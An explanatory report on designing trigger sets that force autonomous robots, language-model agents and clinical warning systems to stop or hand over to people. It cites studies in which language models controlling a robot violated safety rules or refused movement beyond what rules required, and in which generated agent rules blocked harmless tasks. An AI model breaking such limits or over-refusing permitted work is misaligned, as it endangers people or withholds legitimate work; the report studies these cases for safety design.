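# Trigger sets for autonomous systems in healthcare and robotics: choosing, testing and maintaining the conditions that force a stop or a handover

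## What is a trigger set, and what must it get right?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions and acts on them without direct human control. The people who build and deploy it decide when it must not continue alone, and they write those occasions down as triggers. A *trigger* is an observable condition paired with the response that must follow when that condition becomes true. All the triggers that apply to one system in one setting make up its *trigger set*. The terminology varies between sources. LAAS-CNRS, a French research laboratory, uses "safety rules" for requirements that tie observable variables to interventions. *Safety Trigger Conditions for Critical Autonomous Systems* sets out a process for deriving such conditions from a risk analysis, using a robotic walking frame as its example.

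An imaginary robotic cart carries samples, linen and medicines between a hospital's pharmacy and its wards. The cart's trigger set has four entries.

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| A person is less than 1.0 m ahead | Stop until the way is clear |
| The robot's estimate of its own position is too uncertain | Stop, and ask a member of staff for help |
| A drawer is open | Keep the wheels locked until someone closes it |
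| A patient asks for medicine | Give out nothing; call the ward nurse with the bed number and the request |

*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) describes a trigger set of five rules for a humanoid robot that takes its orders through a large language model. If the camera disconnects, the robot must stop. If a person is within 1.0 m, it may move at no more than 30% of full speed, and within 0.5 m it must not move at all. If the battery is below 15%, it must sit down and refuse further movement. It must also reject any command that would take it out of its workspace. Two conditions can hold at once, so the rules are ranked by priority, with the 0.5 m stop at the top.

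The responses differ in how much of the task continues and in who decides what happens next. Slowing down lets the task continue, while a stop suspends it and requires the designer to choose whether the robot may restart by itself. The emergency stop in *RoboAssist* (2026), a paper on a humanoid that assists surgeons, latches, so the robot makes no further task motion until it receives an explicit recovery signal from outside. A *fallback* is a simpler or more limited mode. For example, the delivery robot might keep to one mapped corridor at low speed after losing a camera.

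When a robot asks for help, it keeps its task and a person supplies what is missing. The robot in *Help, Anyone?* (2016) was to stop and tell the user "I am lost" once its uncertainty about its position reached a pre-set limit, because the risk of collision would then be too high. *Escalation*, or handing over, passes the decision to a person with authority over it, along with the facts needed to make it. The nurse who comes about the medicine decides whether the patient gets the drug, rather than helping the robot finish its round. If a task cannot continue at all, the response should end in a stable state, which engineers call a minimal risk condition.

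### Completeness, soundness and permissiveness

A trigger set is *complete* if every hazardous course of events on a stated list fires some trigger early enough for the response to work. For one such course of events, let T be the moment at which harm would occur if nothing intervened, and t the moment at which a trigger's condition becomes true. Let d be the time the system takes to detect the condition, and r the lead that the response needs in order to avert the harm. The set is complete for the list if every course of events on it has at least one trigger for which

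T − t ≥ d + r.

Suppose the delivery robot drives at 1.0 m/s towards a patient who is standing still, takes 0.3 s to register her, and brakes at 1.0 m/s². Braking uses up 0.5 m, which the robot would otherwise cover in 0.5 s, so d + r comes to 0.8 s. A trigger at 1.0 m gives a full second and suffices. A trigger at 0.5 m fires every time and is too late every time. Now let the patient walk towards the robot at 1.0 m/s. The gap closes twice as fast, the 1.0 m trigger gives only half a second, and the two meet while the robot is still moving at about 0.8 m/s. So the same trigger is complete for a list that contains only standing patients and incomplete for a list that includes walking ones. A claim of completeness means little until its author shows the list. (The stretch in which harm is approaching but still avoidable is a *warning state*, and a good trigger fires inside it.)

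A *missed hazard* is a hazardous course of events in which no trigger fired in time. *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) describes one. In a narrow corridor, the robot is supposed to back out and let an oncoming person pass, but it can enter that mode only after an earlier mode change, which requires the person to have stopped. When the researchers tested a person who never stops, such as someone looking at a phone, the condition was never met and the test always ended in a collision. The sensors had detected the person, so the fault was in the choice of condition.

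The definition also assumes that the response is available. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated car that reaches a construction site it cannot handle and calls a remote operator, who steers it through. If the radio link degrades halfway, the hazard remains even though the trigger fired on time, because the operator cannot control the car and the car's own driving system is outside the conditions its engineers designed it for.

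The other requirement, *soundness*, is that a trigger fires only when a stop or an escalation is warranted. An unwarranted stop or escalation is called a *false stop*. The two requirements give four cases.

| | Stop or escalation warranted | Not warranted |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger fired in time** | Correct intervention | False stop: a failure of soundness |
| **No trigger fired in time** | Missed hazard: a failure of completeness or of detection | Normal work |

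Someone must define beforehand what makes a stop or handover warranted, because the outcome alone is not enough to judge it. When a robot stops and nobody gets hurt, the stop may have prevented an injury or interrupted a harmless delivery.

*Permissiveness* is the degree to which a trigger set leaves the system able to do its task. It does not appear in the table because it depends on how much each response restricts the system as well as on how often triggers fire. Bajrami and colleagues separate the two when they grade the behaviour of language models. With a person at 0.8 m, their rule allows movement at 30% speed. A model that refuses to move at all has recognised the right condition but restricted movement more than the rule required, which they call overcompliance. *Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems* treats permissiveness as a design problem and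 includes the robot's desired tasks in the specification of its safety rules. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) likewise requires a runtime monitor to make the system safer without making it less available.

Each requirement is easy to meet on its own. An empty trigger set never produces a false stop. A delivery robot with its wheels permanently locked never runs anyone over, though it would still fail if the list of hazards included late medicines. In healthcare, doing nothing is also a hazard. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, point out that a medical device's decision not to increase a patient's medication could cause harm by delaying treatment.

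In this report, a trigger set is complete if it catches everything on the list and sound if it never fires needlessly. Program analysis uses the words nearly the other way round. There, "sound" usually means that an analysis misses no error of the kind it looks for, and "complete" means that it raises no false alarms. "Permissive" also has a second use, in the specification of operating conditions.

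### The operational design domain

A trigger set is specific to a machine and the conditions it is designed to operate in, which are called its *operational design domain* (ODD). The term comes from road vehicles, where the standard SAE J3016 includes the environment, geography, time of day and features of the road or traffic among those conditions. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, writes an ODD specification as a set of logical statements about measurable attributes, joined by "and". His example is a vehicle that may drive only on motorways, only where there are no pedestrians, and only up to 60 km/h. Monitoring the ODD means checking whether all the statements are true of the current time and place. As soon as one is false, the vehicle has left its ODD, so being outside the ODD can serve as a trigger condition.

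Engineers do not agree on what "operational design domain" (ODD) means. In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins collected six definitions, including everything a vehicle can meet on the road and only a subset of the situations a human driver could deal with. They doubted that people could rely on ODDs to demonstrate safety while definitions differed this much, and proposed an "operational domain model" instead. Hawkins and colleagues also use that model, and treat ODD as the car industry's term for it.

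Deciding how much detail to include in the description of the domain is harder than naming it. An entry for "walls" does not distinguish translucent walls, which some sensors, such as lidar (ranging by laser), cannot detect, and an entry for "people" does not distinguish children from adults. But each added distinction multiplies the combinations to analyse. Osborne and Hawkins therefore start with a coarse description and add detail only where safety analysis shows it is needed. Their example, which is close to the imaginary one above, is a robot that carries small packages around a university building. They found that the robot is effectively blind at 11 lux or less when the lights are out and the infrared camera is broken. No single reading would reveal this danger, so a trigger for it has to combine the light level, the state of the lamps and the state of the camera.

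The same machine needs different triggers in different settings. *Real-Time Visual Localisation in a Tagged Environment* (2017) describes robotised warehouses in which the whole system shuts down as soon as a person enters the protected area. This rule is simple, but it reduces productivity because every robot stops, even those far from the person. It is workable only because people seldom enter. On a hospital ward, people are always nearby, so a delivery robot following the same rule could not make its deliveries.

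The hazards change along with the traffic. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) reports that any unexpected fright could endanger residents in care homes for older people, so a robot may do harm without touching anyone. A stopping distance that suits a pharmacist may be too short for a frail resident who has not heard the robot coming. Escalation must also change in a private home, where there is no ward nurse to call. The National Engineering Policy Centre's *Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (2023) did not study care in domestic settings, but expected unique challenges there if systems run unsupervised.

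### Who draws up the list

No single party has the knowledge to write all four of the delivery robot's triggers. The manufacturer knows the brakes and sensors, so it can set the 1.0 m distance and the limit on position uncertainty. The hospital knows its corridors and staffing, so it decides where and when the robot may go and who is called when it is lost. For the package robot, Osborne and Hawkins class such limits as restrictions imposed by the customer, and the first version barred stairways and toilets. They add that these restrictions are not safety requirements, though they sometimes help with safety. Clinicians have to decide which requests need a nurse and how soon, because the trigger about medicine can't be derived from an analysis of the robot's wheels and brakes.

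Regulators decide what evidence the others must show. In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees software and AI that count as medical devices. The National Engineering Policy Centre wanted autonomous systems in healthcare to run only inside a "safety envelope" with clear boundaries and human oversight at critical points. This proposal outlines a trigger set but does not specify who sets the boundaries.

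The people who judge a risk acceptable are often not the people who bear it. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to document and communicate the basis for that judgement. They give the example of cars, where engineers make the judgement but occupants and other road users bear the risk. Similarly, a patient in a hospital corridor bears the risk of a robot's stopping distance but had no part in choosing it.

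### Why the list is hard to get right

The most basic difficulty is that analysts can miss a hazard. Hawkins and colleagues accept that a complex, open environment such as a city street has too many possible scenarios to specify exhaustively. Analysts don't assess the hazardous scenarios they miss, and so don't mitigate them. The way people write specifications can make this worse. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, a system may operate at every value of any attribute its specification doesn't mention. A delivery robot whose ODD never mentions wet floors would then be allowed to drive on them. Some trigger sets add a catch-all trigger, such as staff worry, which isn't tied to a specific hazard and is meant to cover what the list omits.

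Sensors can also fail to detect a hazard that is on the list. Osborne and Hawkins tested their robot's sensors on a cardboard box, a five-castor office chair and a transparent container, and found that no single sensor detected all three under all lighting conditions. Designers often use an indirect measure instead. One car in the York guidance has a rainfall limit but cannot measure rainfall directly, so it relies on the fast setting of its automatic wipers. This works because the wipers reach that setting before the rain reaches the limit.

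Other conditions have no obvious measurable stand-in. Bajrami and colleagues call a rule context-dependent when its condition or response depends on meaning that no measured variable captures, as in "pause if the operator appears distracted". The delivery robot's fourth trigger is one such rule. A patient who says that her head is killing her may be asking for medicine, and no threshold can determine whether she is. Such rules are the main reason for using a language model, but the researchers first checked whether models could follow the five plain numerical rules. They ran four inexpensive models through scripted sessions of 100 commands with synthetic sensor readings. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at or near zero violations, while GPT-4o-mini committed up to 13 in a session. Shortening the conversation history cut the average number of behavioural issues by 42–57% for the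 three cloud models, yet GPT-4o-mini's violations rose from 3.8 to 7.2 per session. These results are text-only, and stronger models may well do better. They still support the researchers' preference for leaving numerical limits to a conventional monitor, and they show why needless caution and violations should be counted separately.

A trigger set also depends on the people who respond to it. A nurse who has answered twenty pointless calls from a robot in one shift has good reason to finish what she is doing before she answers the next. Hawkins and colleagues note that people are generally poor at monitoring an autonomous system for long periods and often miss the need to intervene. Even a willing person takes time to respond, and drivers have needed around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering of an automated car after taking over. That time is part of r in the inequality above. If staff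 learn from false stops to respond slowly, r gets longer, and a trigger set that was complete at installation can become incomplete even if the robot has not changed.

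## How are a robot's stop conditions derived from its hazards?

The delivery robot's first trigger fires at 1.0 m, a distance engineers choose by working backwards from the harm. They list the ways the robot could hurt someone, restate each as a condition that must always hold, and set a threshold far enough before the danger for a response to work. Then they choose the response and check that it prevents the harm and still lets the robot do its job. Researchers at LAAS-CNRS have turned this into a step-by-step method and tried it on a walking frame, a factory robot and an airport robot.

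### Finding the hazards

The method starts from HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a team exercise that dates from the 1960s. The team applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", to each part of a design. Each pairing of a guide word with a part suggests a way events could depart from the plan. HAZOP-UML, a LAAS-CNRS technique, applies the guide words to diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for software designs. One kind of UML diagram shows, in order, the messages that pass between a person and a robot. For each message, the team can ask what would happen if it never came, came late or had the wrong content.

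In *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, Masson (2019) applied the technique to a robot that the French company Sterela was developing to measure the brightness of runway lights at night. In one message, the operator loads a map. Applying the guide word "other than" gives a deviation in which the operator loads the wrong map, and the robot may then plan a route through a prohibited area. The analysts rated the severity as high and recommended marking the prohibited areas physically and monitoring the robot's distance to them. The diagrams contained 47 messages and 24 conditions, which gave 1,623 possible deviations. The analysts interpreted 226 of these, gave 97 a severity above zero, and ended up with ten hazards.

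Many deviations occur while every part is working. In *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*, Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016) describe a factory robot, with an arm on a mobile platform, that presents its gripper to the user. Under the guide word "later", the gripper arrives after the user has stopped paying attention, and the arm may hit them.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies a related technique to MammoBot, a research prototype with two arms that hold up patients with little upper-body strength during a breast X-ray. Staff can't support these patients themselves because of the radiation. The researchers used SHARD, an adaptation of HAZOP for computer-based systems, and applied its five guide words (omission, commission, early, late and value) to a UML diagram of the whole procedure. At one step, the system checks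 whether a fault has occurred. Two rows from the analysis of that step follow.

| Guide word | Deviation | Effect | Recommendation | Hazard level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | The system registers a fault after a momentary glitch | Needless stop in mid-motion | Require the fault to persist over several samples before it triggers a stop | Low |
| Late | Slow polling or heavy filtering delays detection | Motion or X-ray exposure continues longer than is safe | Keep a fast stop path and set a maximum detection time | High |

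The two recommendations pull against each other. If the system takes a sample every 0.05 s and waits for five faulty ones in a row, it loses 0.2 s between the first and the fifth. Designers can tolerate that only if the 0.2 s fits inside the maximum detection time, and the hazard levels indicate which limit should win. (How many samples to wait for also depends on how often the sensor glitches.)

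Stefanakos and colleagues then used System-Theoretic Process Analysis to look for actions by the radiographer or the patient that are unsafe even when every component works. For example, a radiographer may accept a posture before the patient has settled, or a patient may move away before the arms have returned to rest. Partly because of such cases, the researchers also required the X-ray to stay locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms. They worked from a planned procedure and expert judgement, so the study identifies hazards the participants could foresee but doesn't measure how often they occur.

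### From a hazard to an invariant

Some hazards are better handled by protections other than triggers. Masson assigned five of the airport robot's ten hazards to operating rules, such as having the control tower confirm which runway is closed, and one to the robot's mechanical structure. The other four were left to the *safety monitor*, a separate component that observes the robot and can intervene when its main software fails.

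For each hazard, the analyst writes a *safety invariant*, a logical statement that must stay true of observable variables. "The robot must not go too fast" becomes v < vmax, where v is the robot's speed. The analyst treats any state that violates the invariant as catastrophic and assumes that the robot can't recover from it.

Some hazards don't translate so directly. One of the ten was that nobody could clear the runway for an emergency landing. The robot was originally meant to drive itself away, but that would have required a trustworthy battery, navigation system and set of motors. Masson proposed that the operator fetch the robot instead. The operator works in the dark, often far from the robot, and needs to know where it is. Masson assumed that the position the robot transmits is correct, so the operator could lose the robot only if the radio link failed. The invariant became "the robot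 must not move if the communication is not operational", which no longer mentions runways or aircraft. Masson acknowledges that no method exists for this translation and that it relies on the analyst's expertise. This is a weak point in an otherwise systematic procedure, because a later check can only test the invariant that the analyst wrote.

Writing the invariant can also show that the robot lacks a sensor. Sterela's robot carries its light meter on an arm at its side, 15–20 cm above the lamps, and must not hit people with it. The robot's two laser scanners near the ground could not distinguish a low lamp from a standing person. With only these scanners, any safe rule would have kept the robot away from the lamps it was supposed to measure, so the designers added a third scanner on the arm. The rule still assumed that low obstacles were stationary and that an operating rule kept vehicles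 off the runway, so that the fastest thing approaching the robot would be a pedestrian at about 5 km/h.

### Margins and warning states

An invariant is not yet a trigger. If the monitor waits until the robot reaches its maximum speed, it brakes too late. The analyst therefore sets a threshold below the limit, and the gap between the two is the *margin*. For the airport robot's speed, this gives three bands:

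- safe, if v is below vmax − margin
- warning, if v is between vmax − margin and vmax
- catastrophic, if v is at or above vmax.

Even in the worst case, the margin has to leave time for detection and response (d + r in the earlier inequality).

For a stopping distance, the calculation is short. Take the delivery robot again, with a quicker sensor than before and a patient who is standing still. It drives at 1.0 m/s, takes 0.2 s to react and brakes at 1 m/s². It covers 0.2 m before the brakes act. Braking from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, which is 0.5 m here. The threshold must therefore be at least

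vτ + v²/2a + e = 0.2 m + 0.5 m + e = 0.7 m + e,

where τ is the reaction time and e is the most by which the sensor may overstate the distance. If e is 0.1 m, the robot has to start its stop at 0.8 m.

Speed matters most, because braking distance grows with its square. At 2.0 m/s the robot needs 2.4 m plus sensor error, and at 0.5 m/s it needs less than 0.25 m. A filter that waits 0.2 s for a reading to persist adds another 0.2 m at 1.0 m/s.

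People who are walking need a larger threshold. For industrial robots that share a workspace with people, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (2016) defines a protective separation distance, the smallest gap that still lets the robot stop before contact. In simplified letters,

S = H + R + B + C + Z₁ + Z₂.

Under the specification, designers who do not measure the person's speed assume 1.6 m/s. The delivery robot, which needs 0.2 s to react and 1.0 s to brake, then has these values:

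| Term | Meaning | Delivery robot at 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| H | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 m/s × 1.2 s = 1.92 m |
| R | Distance the robot covers before it brakes | 0.20 m |
| B | Braking distance | 0.50 m |
| C | How far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | Depends on the sensor |
| Z₁, Z₂ | Uncertainty in the person's position and in the robot's | Depends on the sensors |

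The first three terms come to 2.62 m, nearly four times the distance for a standing patient. A robot that stopped whenever anyone came that close would make few deliveries on a ward. Most of the distance is what the person walks before the robot stops, so it shrinks if the robot can stop sooner. At 0.3 m/s the robot stops within half a second, and the three terms fall to about 0.9 m. A designer can therefore have the robot slow down when someone approaches and stop only if they come closer, as in the two distance rules for the humanoid that Bajrami and colleagues tested.

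In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization revised ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, and moved the specification's requirements for collaborative work, including the formula, into Part 2. That part covers robot applications and the cells in which robots work, while Part 1 covers the robot itself. A hospital can use the formula for a delivery robot, but the standard is written for industry. The formula does not help with MammoBot's main task, because the robot has to hold the patient. Stefanakos and colleagues judge the existing collaborative-robot standards too general for such close contact.

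### When there is no room for a margin

A margin requires values between safe and catastrophic, and some variables have none. *Définition de règles de sécurité-innocuité vérifiables en ligne pour des systèmes autonomes* (Mekki-Mokhtar, Blanquart and colleagues, 2011) describes how to handle such variables, as part of work on MIRAS, a robotic rollator (walking frame) for older people who have trouble walking or finding their way. The procedure starts from a safety condition, meaning one sufficient to avoid a dangerous situation.

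1. If the monitor cannot observe the variables in the condition, the designers look for additional sensors.
2. If the variables leave room for a margin on their values, the analyst sets one.
3. If they do not, the analyst considers whether the condition may be false for a short time without harm. If so, the permitted time serves as a *temporal margin*.
4. If the condition may never be false, the monitor has no time to act. The designers must use another mechanism, such as an interlock, or else revise the robot's specification, design or use.

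Suppose a walking frame may roll only while both of the user's hands are on the handles. A hand is either on or off, so there is no threshold to set. If the frame can safely roll for half a second after a hand slips, the monitor has that long to apply the brakes. An *interlock* instead makes the dangerous action impossible until its conditions hold. MammoBot's X-ray lock is an interlock, which suits the case because an exposure that has started has already given the patient a dose.

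Mekki-Mokhtar and colleagues derived more than thirty safety rules for the walking frame and wrote them in a formal language that can express time limits. *Safety Trigger Conditions for Critical Autonomous Systems* (2012) gave the conditions under which a margin exists. The 2011 paper calls for the robot's designers and safety experts to choose the margin's size together, because a wider margin usually makes the robot safer but less available.

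### Choosing the rules and checking them

A rule pairs a warning state with an intervention, such as braking. An analyst can write the rule by hand when there is one variable and one intervention, but can easily overlook a combination when there are several of each. The LAAS-CNRS Safety Monitoring Framework, which Mathilde Machin and colleagues described in the 2018 paper *SMOF*, searches for the rules automatically.

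The analyst describes how the observed variables can change, which states are catastrophic and what each intervention does. SMOF then assigns interventions to warning states and passes each candidate set of rules to NuSMV, a *model checker*. A model checker is a program that examines every state a finite model can reach, whereas a test examines only the runs that somebody tried. It checks two properties, here in the notation of computation tree logic:

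- **Safety:** AG(¬cata). On every possible path, the system is never in a catastrophic state.
- **Permissiveness:** AG(EF(s)), for every state s that is not catastrophic. Wherever the system has got to, some path still leads to s.

The second property rules out the trivial solution of keeping the brakes on permanently.

The model for the airport robot's speed limit has three states, one for each speed band. Braking keeps the speed from rising only if the robot has just entered the warning band, because after a while there its speed may already be barely below the limit. SMOF finds one solution, which is to brake as soon as the speed enters the warning band.

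The factory robot is a harder case. Its arm must be folded whenever the platform moves faster than a set speed, and the monitor can apply the brakes or lock the arm. There are three warning states and four ways to combine the interventions in each (neither, either one or both), which makes 4³ = 64 candidate sets. SMOF arranges them as a tree and discards branches that cannot succeed. If the monitor has only the brakes, it must never let the platform go fast, which is safe but fails the permissiveness check. If it can also lock the arm in the folded position, the platform can move at full speed. The folded-arm rule is one of 13 invariants that Masson, Machin and colleagues report for the robot, after a hazard analysis with 100 deviations of non-zero severity.

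Sometimes no set of rules passes. The airport robot must stay out of prohibited areas, and its monitor's only intervention is a full stop. After the stop, the robot's distance to the area can't change, so it can't return to the states in which it was far away. Masson had to weaken the second property to EF(s), which requires only that each state be reachable from the starting point. In practice, a person then has to move the robot and restart it. A rule can also pass the weaker property whether it puts one state or nearly all of them out of reach after a stop. Masson therefore added tools to SMOF that show which states a set of rules cuts off, let the analyst specify the functions that matter, and suggest new interventions.

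SMOF handles one invariant at a time, so the analyst must check the rules against each other as a last step. Masson gives the example of a car with one rule to brake when it is too close to the car in front and another to speed up when the car behind is too close. Each rule makes sense alone, but the car cannot obey both in dense traffic.

NuSMV's proof is about the model, not the robot itself. The model of the speed limit has a single variable for speed, so it doesn't distinguish the true speed from the measured one. The proof therefore assumes that the monitor's sensors are perfect, unless the analyst has made the margin wide enough to absorb their errors. A margin can absorb an error of 0.1 m, but it can't compensate for a sensor that detects nothing. In 2016, a Knightscope security robot drove into a toddler at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley. The child had fallen to the ground and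 the robot could not detect him, so a distance rule would not have fired at any threshold.

The proof also depends on the analyst's assumptions about how the variables can change. In the speed model, speed cannot jump from the safe band to the catastrophic one, which is reasonable because a heavy machine needs time to accelerate. But distance to a person can jump. If someone steps out of a doorway 0.4 m in front of the delivery robot, the distance falls from several metres to 0.4 m between one reading and the next, skipping the 0.8 m at which the robot could still have stopped. Rules that passed the check on the assumption that distance changes gradually would fail here.

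### The same structure for language-model agents

Rules of this form can also constrain agents that plan their actions with a large language model. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule has an event, a condition to check when the event occurs, and an enforcement. In that language, "trigger" means only the event and "predicate" means the condition, so a complete rule corresponds to a trigger in the sense used so far.

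In one rule for an agent that controls a robotic arm in household tasks, the event is that the agent is about to pour something, the predicate is that the target isn't on a list of things that may get wet, and the enforcement is to stop. If told to fill a mug and empty it over a laptop, the agent can find, fill and pick up the mug, but it cannot pour. Other enforcements ask the user for approval, make the language model reconsider, or carry out a preset action. The pouring rule is an interlock and needs no margin, because the check comes before the action. Checking a condition took about a millisecond, in runs that averaged almost ten seconds. Margins are needed when the agent drives a car, and one of the vehicle rules increases the following distance once the car in front is within 10 m.

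Wang and colleagues tested the household rules on a benchmark with ten categories of dangerous task, such as fire hazards and electric shock, and a set of safe tasks. The agent completed between 0% and 79% of the dangerous tasks in each category without the rules, and none with them. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a relative drop of about 7%. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the benchmark, which makes the perfect score less surprising. Twelve rules covered 250 dangerous cases, and the pouring rule covered 96 of them.

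Wang and colleagues then had o1, an OpenAI language model that has since been superseded, write rules itself. They gave it ten safety guidelines they had summarised from the benchmark, a few sample rules and 25 of the 250 dangerous cases. On the remaining cases, they report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. Precision is the share of interventions that were warranted (soundness), and recall is the share of dangerous cases that the rules caught (completeness). On these figures, the rules missed nearly three dangerous cases in ten. However, the paper also describes 95.56% as the share of dangerous cases that the rules stopped, which is the definition of recall, so it is unclear which kind of error was more common.

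Some of the generated rules were too broad or too narrow. o1 turned the guideline against pouring liquids where it would be unsafe into a rule that banned all pouring, so the agent couldn't water a houseplant. Another rule was meant to stop the agent from putting things on the stove that must not be heated, but it missed a kettle full of wine. In a separate test with agents that write and run code, some rules against deleting sensitive files recognised only the files named in the examples. A newer model might make fewer of these mistakes, but someone would still need to tell it which outcomes to prevent, as the researchers did with their ten guidelines.

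The LAAS-CNRS method also protects only against hazards that the analyst identified. NuSMV can show that no catastrophic state is reachable, but the analyst decides which states are catastrophic and which variables the model contains. Suppose a patient is sitting two metres from the delivery robot's path, with her drip tube hanging across it. The robot catches the tube and pulls the needle out of her arm. The distance trigger doesn't fire because she was never within 0.8 m of the robot, and the model still passes every check because it has no variable for the tube.

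## How do clinicians choose the conditions that bring in a human?

Patients whose hearts stop on an ordinary hospital ward have often shown warning signs for hours beforehand in their breathing, pulse or blood pressure. In 1990 Liverpool Hospital in Sydney set up a team of intensive-care staff that any nurse or doctor could call when a patient met any one of a short list of criteria. Hospitals in many countries now have such *rapid response teams*, also known as medical emergency teams, and their calling criteria are the longest-tested trigger sets in medicine.

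### Single limits and summed scores

Hillman, Chen and colleagues (2005) reported the largest early test of these teams, the Australian MERIT trial, in *Introduction of the Medical Emergency Team (MET) System*. The trial used typical criteria for calling a team.

| Sign | Call the team if |
|---|---|
| Airway | It is threatened |
| Breathing | It stops, or the rate is below 5 or above 36 a minute |
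| Circulation | The heart stops, the pulse is below 40 or above 140, or systolic blood pressure is below 90 mmHg |
| Consciousness | The patient's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale falls by more than 2 points, or seizures are repeated or prolonged |
| Other | Staff are seriously worried about a patient who meets none of the above |

With a list of conditions, any one of which is enough to call for help, a nurse needs no arithmetic and can memorise the list. But a patient who is moderately abnormal in every respect may meet none of the numerical limits. Summed scores address this by adding up points for each measurement. The most widely used in Britain is the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which the Royal College of Physicians in London published in 2017. It gives each measurement up to three points. A total of 5 or 6 requires an urgent review by a clinician, and 7 or more requires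 an emergency assessment by a team with critical-care skills.

Take an imaginary patient two days after bowel surgery.

| Measurement | Reading | NEWS2 points | MERIT limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 22 a minute | 2 | Above 36 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 | None |
| Extra oxygen | No | 0 | None |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 mmHg | 1 | Below 90 |
| Pulse | 112 a minute | 2 | Above 140 |
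| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Fall of more than 2 points |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 1 | None |

She scores 7, so the emergency team is called under NEWS2, but under the MERIT list nobody is called unless a nurse is worried. If her blood pressure were 88 and everything else normal, the team would be called under the MERIT list, but her NEWS2 total would be only 3. NEWS2 therefore also has a single-parameter rule, which requires an urgent review by a ward clinician when any one measurement scores three points.

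NEWS2 also has something like an operational design domain. It isn't meant for children under 16 or for pregnant women. Some patients with chronic lung disease normally have an oxygen saturation of around 90%, which would score three points every time on the standard scale, so NEWS2 has a second oxygen scale on which that reading scores zero. A clinician has to decide which patients should be scored on the second scale.

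Clinicians chose the bands of the original National Early Warning Score (NEWS) by judgement, starting from an earlier score that researchers had fitted to hospital records. Smith, Prytherch and colleagues (2013) then tested NEWS on 198,755 sets of observations. A set taken within 24 hours before a death, cardiac arrest or unexpected move to intensive care scored higher than a set not followed by any of these events about 87% of the time. This result measures how well NEWS ranks patients, but the score that should trigger a call still depends on how many calls the team can answer.

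### Did earlier calls save lives?

MERIT enrolled 23 hospitals without a medical emergency team. After two months of baseline measurement, the researchers randomly assigned 12 hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as before. The first group spent four months preparing their staff, and the comparison then ran for six months. The main outcome combined cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care.

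| Per 1,000 admissions | Without the new team | With the new team |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Main outcome | 5.86 | 5.31 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| Unplanned admissions to intensive care | 4.68 | 4.19 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 |

Calls nearly tripled, but none of the differences in outcome was statistically significant. The events were rare and hospitals varied widely, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Among patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%. MERIT therefore tested the list together with the staff's willingness to use it, and the result can't show that the limits were wrong. In a later analysis of the same hospitals, Chen and colleagues (2009) found fewer cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths where a larger share of calls came early. Early calls may not have caused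 the difference, since better-run hospitals may both call earlier and prevent more of these events in other ways.

Later evidence is mixed. Maharaj and colleagues (2015) pooled 29 studies, most of them before-and-after comparisons, and found that hospital deaths among adults were 13% lower with rapid response teams. A 2021 Cochrane review, which judged study quality more strictly, concluded with low certainty that these systems may make little or no difference to mortality.

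More encouraging recent results come from hospitals that changed how a call begins. At 19 hospitals of the American health system Kaiser Permanente, software calculated each patient's risk every hour and sent alerts to nurses at a remote centre, who reviewed them before contacting the ward. The ward nurse no longer had to notice the score and decide to call, the step that so often failed in MERIT. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, found that deaths within 30 days of an alert were 16% lower in relative terms than among similar patients at hospitals not yet using the alerts. The hospitals adopted the system in stages and not at random, so other changes may explain part of the difference.

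### Staff worry and calls from families

The last entry in the MERIT list, staff worry, is a catch-all trigger. In published Australian audits, it accounted for roughly a quarter to a third of calls, though the share varied between hospitals. A nurse may notice that a patient has gone grey, has stopped joking or is breathing with effort at a normal rate. Douw and colleagues (2015) reviewed 18 studies of such concerns and sorted the signs behind them into ten groups, including changes in breathing, agitation, pain and the patient's own feeling that something is wrong. Some worry is therefore based on signs that nobody has yet made into a criterion.

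Software can measure part of this indirectly. A worried nurse checks a patient more often and writes more notes, and the CONCERN early warning system uses those patterns in the records. In *Real-Time Surveillance System for Patient Deterioration* (2025), Rossetti and colleagues randomised 74 hospital units to use it or not, covering about 60,000 hospital stays. The risk of death at any given time was about 36% lower in the units with the system, and unplanned transfers to intensive care were about 25% more frequent. The increase in transfers would count against the system in a trial like MERIT, which counted every such transfer as a failure, but the researchers interpreted it as earlier rescue.

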